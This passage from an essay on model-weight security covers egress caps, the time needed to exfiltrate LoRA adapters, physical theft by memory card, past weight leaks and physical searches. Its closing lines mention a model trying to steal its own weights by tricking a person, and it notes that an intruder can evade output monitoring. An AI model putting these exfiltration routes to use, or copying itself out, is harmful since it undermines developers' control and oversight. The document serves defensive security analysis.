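Sometimes the only secret is a LoRA adapter, and a thief who takes it can download the public model it was made for. Rinberg estimates from his survey of about 20 colleagues that such a model, run on a team's own premises, would send the team about 0.7 GB a day. At that rate, a thief could extract a 10 MB adapter in 20 minutes and a 200 MB one in about seven hours, which *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* rounds up to eight.

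Such a team could probably manage with a much lower cap. If 20 people share 0.7 GB a day, each receives 35 MB, or 17.5 million tokens at 2 bytes each, the length of 175 short books. A few people running many agents might use that much, but most of the volume is probably packaging around the text, which a purpose-built link could leave out. If each person instead receives a million tokens a day, the length of ten short books, and the text compresses to 1.37 bits per token, the whole team needs 3.4 MB a day.

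| Adapter | At 0.7 GB a day | At 3.4 MB a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MB | 21 minutes | 2.9 days |
| 100 MB | 3.4 hours | 29 days |
| 200 MB | 6.9 hours | 58 days |

It may still be possible to protect a small file if it also has few users. But the lower rate averages about 320 bits per second, so ordinary message headers alone could use up the allowance. A thief could also shorten all these times by storing the adapter at lower precision.

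If the base model is also secret, the adapter is useless without it, so the thief still has to move terabytes. But adapters could help an intruder who trains a student model inside the data centre. If the student is a public model with a LoRA added, the intruder only has to copy out the LoRA, and a 200 MB file takes about three minutes at 100 GB a day. An adapter has far less room for new knowledge than a full model, so this method would suit a thief who wanted one narrow skill better than one who wanted all of the flagship model's capabilities.

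### What size still protects

In response to the objection from distillation, Brundage accepts that many models aren't worth heavy protection, but expects that "there will always be some model weights we want to protect very well", because they cost billions of dollars or perform very sensitive work. In some of those cases, a distilled copy would not be enough for an attacker, who would still want the weights themselves.

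Large models with few users are the best candidates for protection by file size. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Outsiders cannot easily collect millions of answers from such a model, so anyone who wants its capabilities has to get the weights. The file is presumably large, and the model's light traffic allows a low cap on outgoing data.

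A cap gives less protection to a flagship model that is on general sale. It can still delay theft of the full model, including its performance on the long, difficult tasks where student and small models lag most. But it can't stop others from copying the skills that the model shows to millions of customers. Safeguards on what the model will answer may protect those skills better. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to models whose safeguards it thought were weaker.

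A developer can find out how much capability its own smaller models keep by distilling its flagship into students of several sizes and testing them on the tasks it worries about. If a 15 GB student can do those tasks, the cap has to be low enough to stop the theft of a 15 GB file, however large the flagship is.

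## Which routes out avoid the capped connection?

A thief who can carry a memory card out of the building doesn't need to distil or compress the model, because the full weights fit on the card. An egress cap doesn't apply to that route, or to copies of the weights that the developer keeps or sends elsewhere.

### A terabyte in a pocket

A microSD card measures 15 by 11 by 1 millimetres and weighs less than a gram. Manufacturers now sell 2 TB cards, so Kimi K3's 1.56 TB fits on one. Samsung's T5 EVO, a portable solid-state drive, weighs about 100 grams and holds up to 8 TB, enough for five copies. A significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg, weighs at least 8,000 times as much as the card.

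A file is bulky only relative to the channel it has to pass through. Sending Kimi K3 over a 1 Mbit/s link takes 144 days. Someone who walks for ten minutes from the server room to the car park with the same file moves it at

1.56 TB × 8 ÷ 600 seconds = 21 gigabits per second

which is twice the speed of an ordinary data centre link. A courier on a 12-hour flight still averages about 290 Mbit/s.

File size does slow this thief somewhat at the server. A memory card in the common V30 speed class guarantees a write speed of only 30 MB per second, and copying Kimi K3 at that speed would take more than 14 hours. A portable drive writing at 500 MB per second would need 52 minutes. The thief also needs a port that accepts the device and permission to read the whole file. A developer can deny most staff that permission because, as Nevo and colleagues point out, most work with a model doesn't require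 flexible access to its full weights. Staff can use the model through interfaces that resist copying.

Pulling a drive out of a server avoids the capped connection, but a count of the drives would reveal the loss. If the developer encrypts its drives, the thief also needs the key. A typical key is 256 bits, or 32 bytes, and fits on a scrap of paper, so its size gives it no protection.

### The briefcases at Los Alamos

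At least one developer has reportedly moved its weights by hand. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (April 2026), an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of OpenAI's o3 model. The weights were to be installed on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer.

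OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* had announced that the company would work with Microsoft to deploy one of its o-series models on Venado. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in August that o3 was running there on a classified network. The laboratory's announcement doesn't describe the delivery, so the claim about the briefcases relies on Vox's account.

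OpenAI has not disclosed the size of o3, but even a drive holding several terabytes would fit in a pocket. The cases and guards made a tiny object conspicuous and hard to grab, as a 25-ton cask does with spent fuel. In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt had suggested a similar journey, in which a developer could train a model in one data centre and then carry the weights to another, using whatever methods are safest for "very valuable but physically tiny items".

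After the delivery to Los Alamos, a cap at OpenAI's own sites could not limit what left the laboratory. The laboratory's own security has to protect that copy. Vox describes the laboratory's computers as a closed system with no connection to the internet, which is stricter than a cap. But the model also serves scientists at two other weapons laboratories, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, so the network around it extends beyond one building.

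### Every copy needs its own barrier

A developer may have many copies of its weights. The training cluster saves versions during training, and engineers keep backups. Cloud companies may run the model for their own customers, and some customers want it on their premises. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this will probably become less common.

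Capping one site's connection doesn't protect copies stored elsewhere, because an intruder can choose the easiest copy to steal. Suppose a developer caps its main site at 1 Mbit/s but keeps a backup on an ordinary 1 Gbit/s link. A thief who reaches the backup can take a file the size of Kimi K3 in 3.5 hours.

More copies also mean more chances of a failure. If each of *n* sites has the same independent chance *q* of losing the weights in a year, then

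chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If each site has a 1% chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft is about 5% across five sites and 18% across 20. Real sites differ, and one carelessly run site could account for most of the risk.

Some copies are easier to protect than the one that serves customers. Greenblatt thinks a training cluster could have an even tighter upload limit, because it doesn't have to send answers to the public. A backup can stay disconnected until somebody needs it. Copies at a cloud partner or a customer's site are harder to protect, because another organisation controls the cables and the staff, so the developer has to rely on contracts and inspections. If the developer lets a recipient download the weights, a cap on the developer's own network doesn't protect the downloaded copy.

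### The LLaMA leak

Meta lost control of its LLaMA language models this way in 2023. It had offered the weights to researchers who applied for access, and about a week after it began taking requests, the files appeared on 4chan, an anonymous internet forum. Analytics India Magazine traces the leak to a user called "llamanon", who posted the versions with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters as a torrent, a method of sharing files in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others.

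The programmer shawwn (2023) put the full set of LLaMA files at about 235 GB. This is consistent with the four LLaMA models' combined total of about 118 billion parameters, which take up 236 GB at 16 bits per parameter. On 4 March the torrent ran at around 11 MB per second, so a complete download took about six hours.

According to Vice, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta did not deny the leak, and it defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. An egress cap would have helped little, because Meta intended the files to leave. At 10 Mbit/s, each researcher's download would have taken a little over two days, which would probably have delayed the leak by two days. The poster's identity is not public, but the files presumably came from someone Meta had approved.

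By 2024, according to Nevo and colleagues, the weights of at least one leading model had leaked irretrievably, and arguably those of a second had too. The second model was Mistral's, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak required anyone to break into the developer's network. Two public cases can't show which route is most common, because a government that stole weights for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

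### Insiders and searches at the door

Nevo and colleagues treat human intelligence, such as bribing or blackmailing staff, and physical access to the machines as categories of attack separate from hacking. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) includes sophisticated insiders as well as states in its threat model.

A recent criminal case involves both an insider and a physical device, though apparently no weights. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a hidden audio recorder on 30 September in a room its executives used. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port behind a television. Prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer, whom the company has since dismissed. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or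 took weights, source code or customer data. He is presumed innocent, and prosecutors have not alleged that a foreign government directed him (Constantin, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*, 2026).

Proposals for the most secure sites try to limit what any one person can do. RAND's August 2026 design for inference data centres restricts physical access and keeps the software fixed, which should also give people fewer reasons to go in. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues bases its physical rules on ICD 705, the American standard for rooms where officials handle highly classified intelligence. The draft assumes state attackers with budgets of up to $1 billion. Greenblatt proposes having maintenance staff work in groups of five and watch one another at all times, to make it harder to hide a storage device.

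Searching people for storage media is harder than screening them for plutonium, because plutonium emits radiation and a switched-off memory card emits nothing. Guards have to recognise the card by its shape or its few milligrams of metal, which a zip or a dental filling could mask. Greenblatt accepts that metal detectors and X-rays would miss some non-metallic storage devices, but thinks that forcing thieves to use such unusual devices would still help substantially.

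A missed detection also matters much more for weights than for plutonium. A thief who took plutonium half a gram at a time would have to pass the doorway monitor 16,000 times to collect 8 kg, so a monitor that missed half of those trips would still catch the thief. A thief with a memory card needs only one trip, so a search that finds 99 cards out of 100 still leaves a 1% chance of losing the complete weights.

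A thief usually has to bring in an empty memory card before taking out a full one, so searching people in both directions gives guards two chances to find it. If each search finds 90% of cards and the two searches are independent, only 1% of cards get past both. The searches may not be independent, because a hiding place that works on the way in will probably work on the way out. A simpler approach is to ban all personal electronics, so that guards don't have to decide which devices are harmless, and to remove the ports that a card or drive would need.

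### Using the model where it sits

An intruder can also run the model on the developer's own chips, so that only the answers have to leave, not the weights. A text of 100,000 tokens, the length of a short book, takes up about 200 KB and crosses a 1 Mbit/s link in 1.6 seconds, so any cap high enough to serve customers would let it through.

Greenblatt judges such use "probably considerably less bad than full exfiltration", but says it could still cause huge problems. One reason it may be less bad is that the developer can end the misuse by shutting the intruder out, but cannot switch off a stolen copy. The intruder also uses computing time, which somebody may notice. According to Nevo and colleagues, someone who has stolen the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the plan of how its parts fit together) to run the model, and the weights may reveal the architecture.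 After that, nobody monitors what the thief does with the model.

However, an intruder who wanted working code for one cyberattack, or instructions for making one weapon, might get them in an afternoon and have no further use for the model. Greenblatt thinks developers could make it hard to run a model this way without eventually being detected. He suggests logging everything the model writes and having another AI monitor it. This would work better against an intruder who needs the model for months than against one who needs it once, and an intruder who controls the servers may also be able to avoid the logging.

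### What a developer gains by forcing a physical theft

Greenblatt lists ways around an upload limit, including drilling through the walls, having staff smuggle out storage devices, and hiding a small robot in the building during construction to carry the data out later. But he thinks forcing attackers to go this far would be "a big win".

The strongest reason is that physical attempts are hard to repeat. Hackers can work from a country that will not extradite them and try again after a failure. If each remote attempt has a 1% chance of success, attackers who make 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If they have to send people instead and can risk only three attempts, their chance is 27%, even if each attempt is ten times as likely to work. These numbers are invented, but they show why a limit on the number of attempts can matter more than the difficulty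 of each one.

People on site can also be arrested. In the OpenAI case, the FBI's investigation led to an arrest nine days after the company found the recorder. According to Constantin, the engineer had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for three days later, and prosecutors had argued for keeping the case sealed because he might flee. Whatever the court decides about him, American police could not have arrested a hacker working from abroad so easily.

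Capping the connection helps less against the most capable states, which already recruit agents and break into buildings. They can also put pressure on an employee from a distance, for example by threatening relatives who live under their control. Such a state needs to succeed only once. IAPS warns that the AI data centres now under construction are not on track to be secure against advanced state attackers. If a developer installs a strict cap in a weakly guarded building, these attackers may simply break in instead.

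The gain also disappears if another copy can be reached from the internet, since attackers would then have no reason to send anyone. But if every copy is behind a strict cap or has no outside connection, the need for physical theft would exclude many criminal groups and most lone hackers. It would also obstruct a model that tried to steal its own weights, because the model would have to persuade or trick a person into carrying them out.
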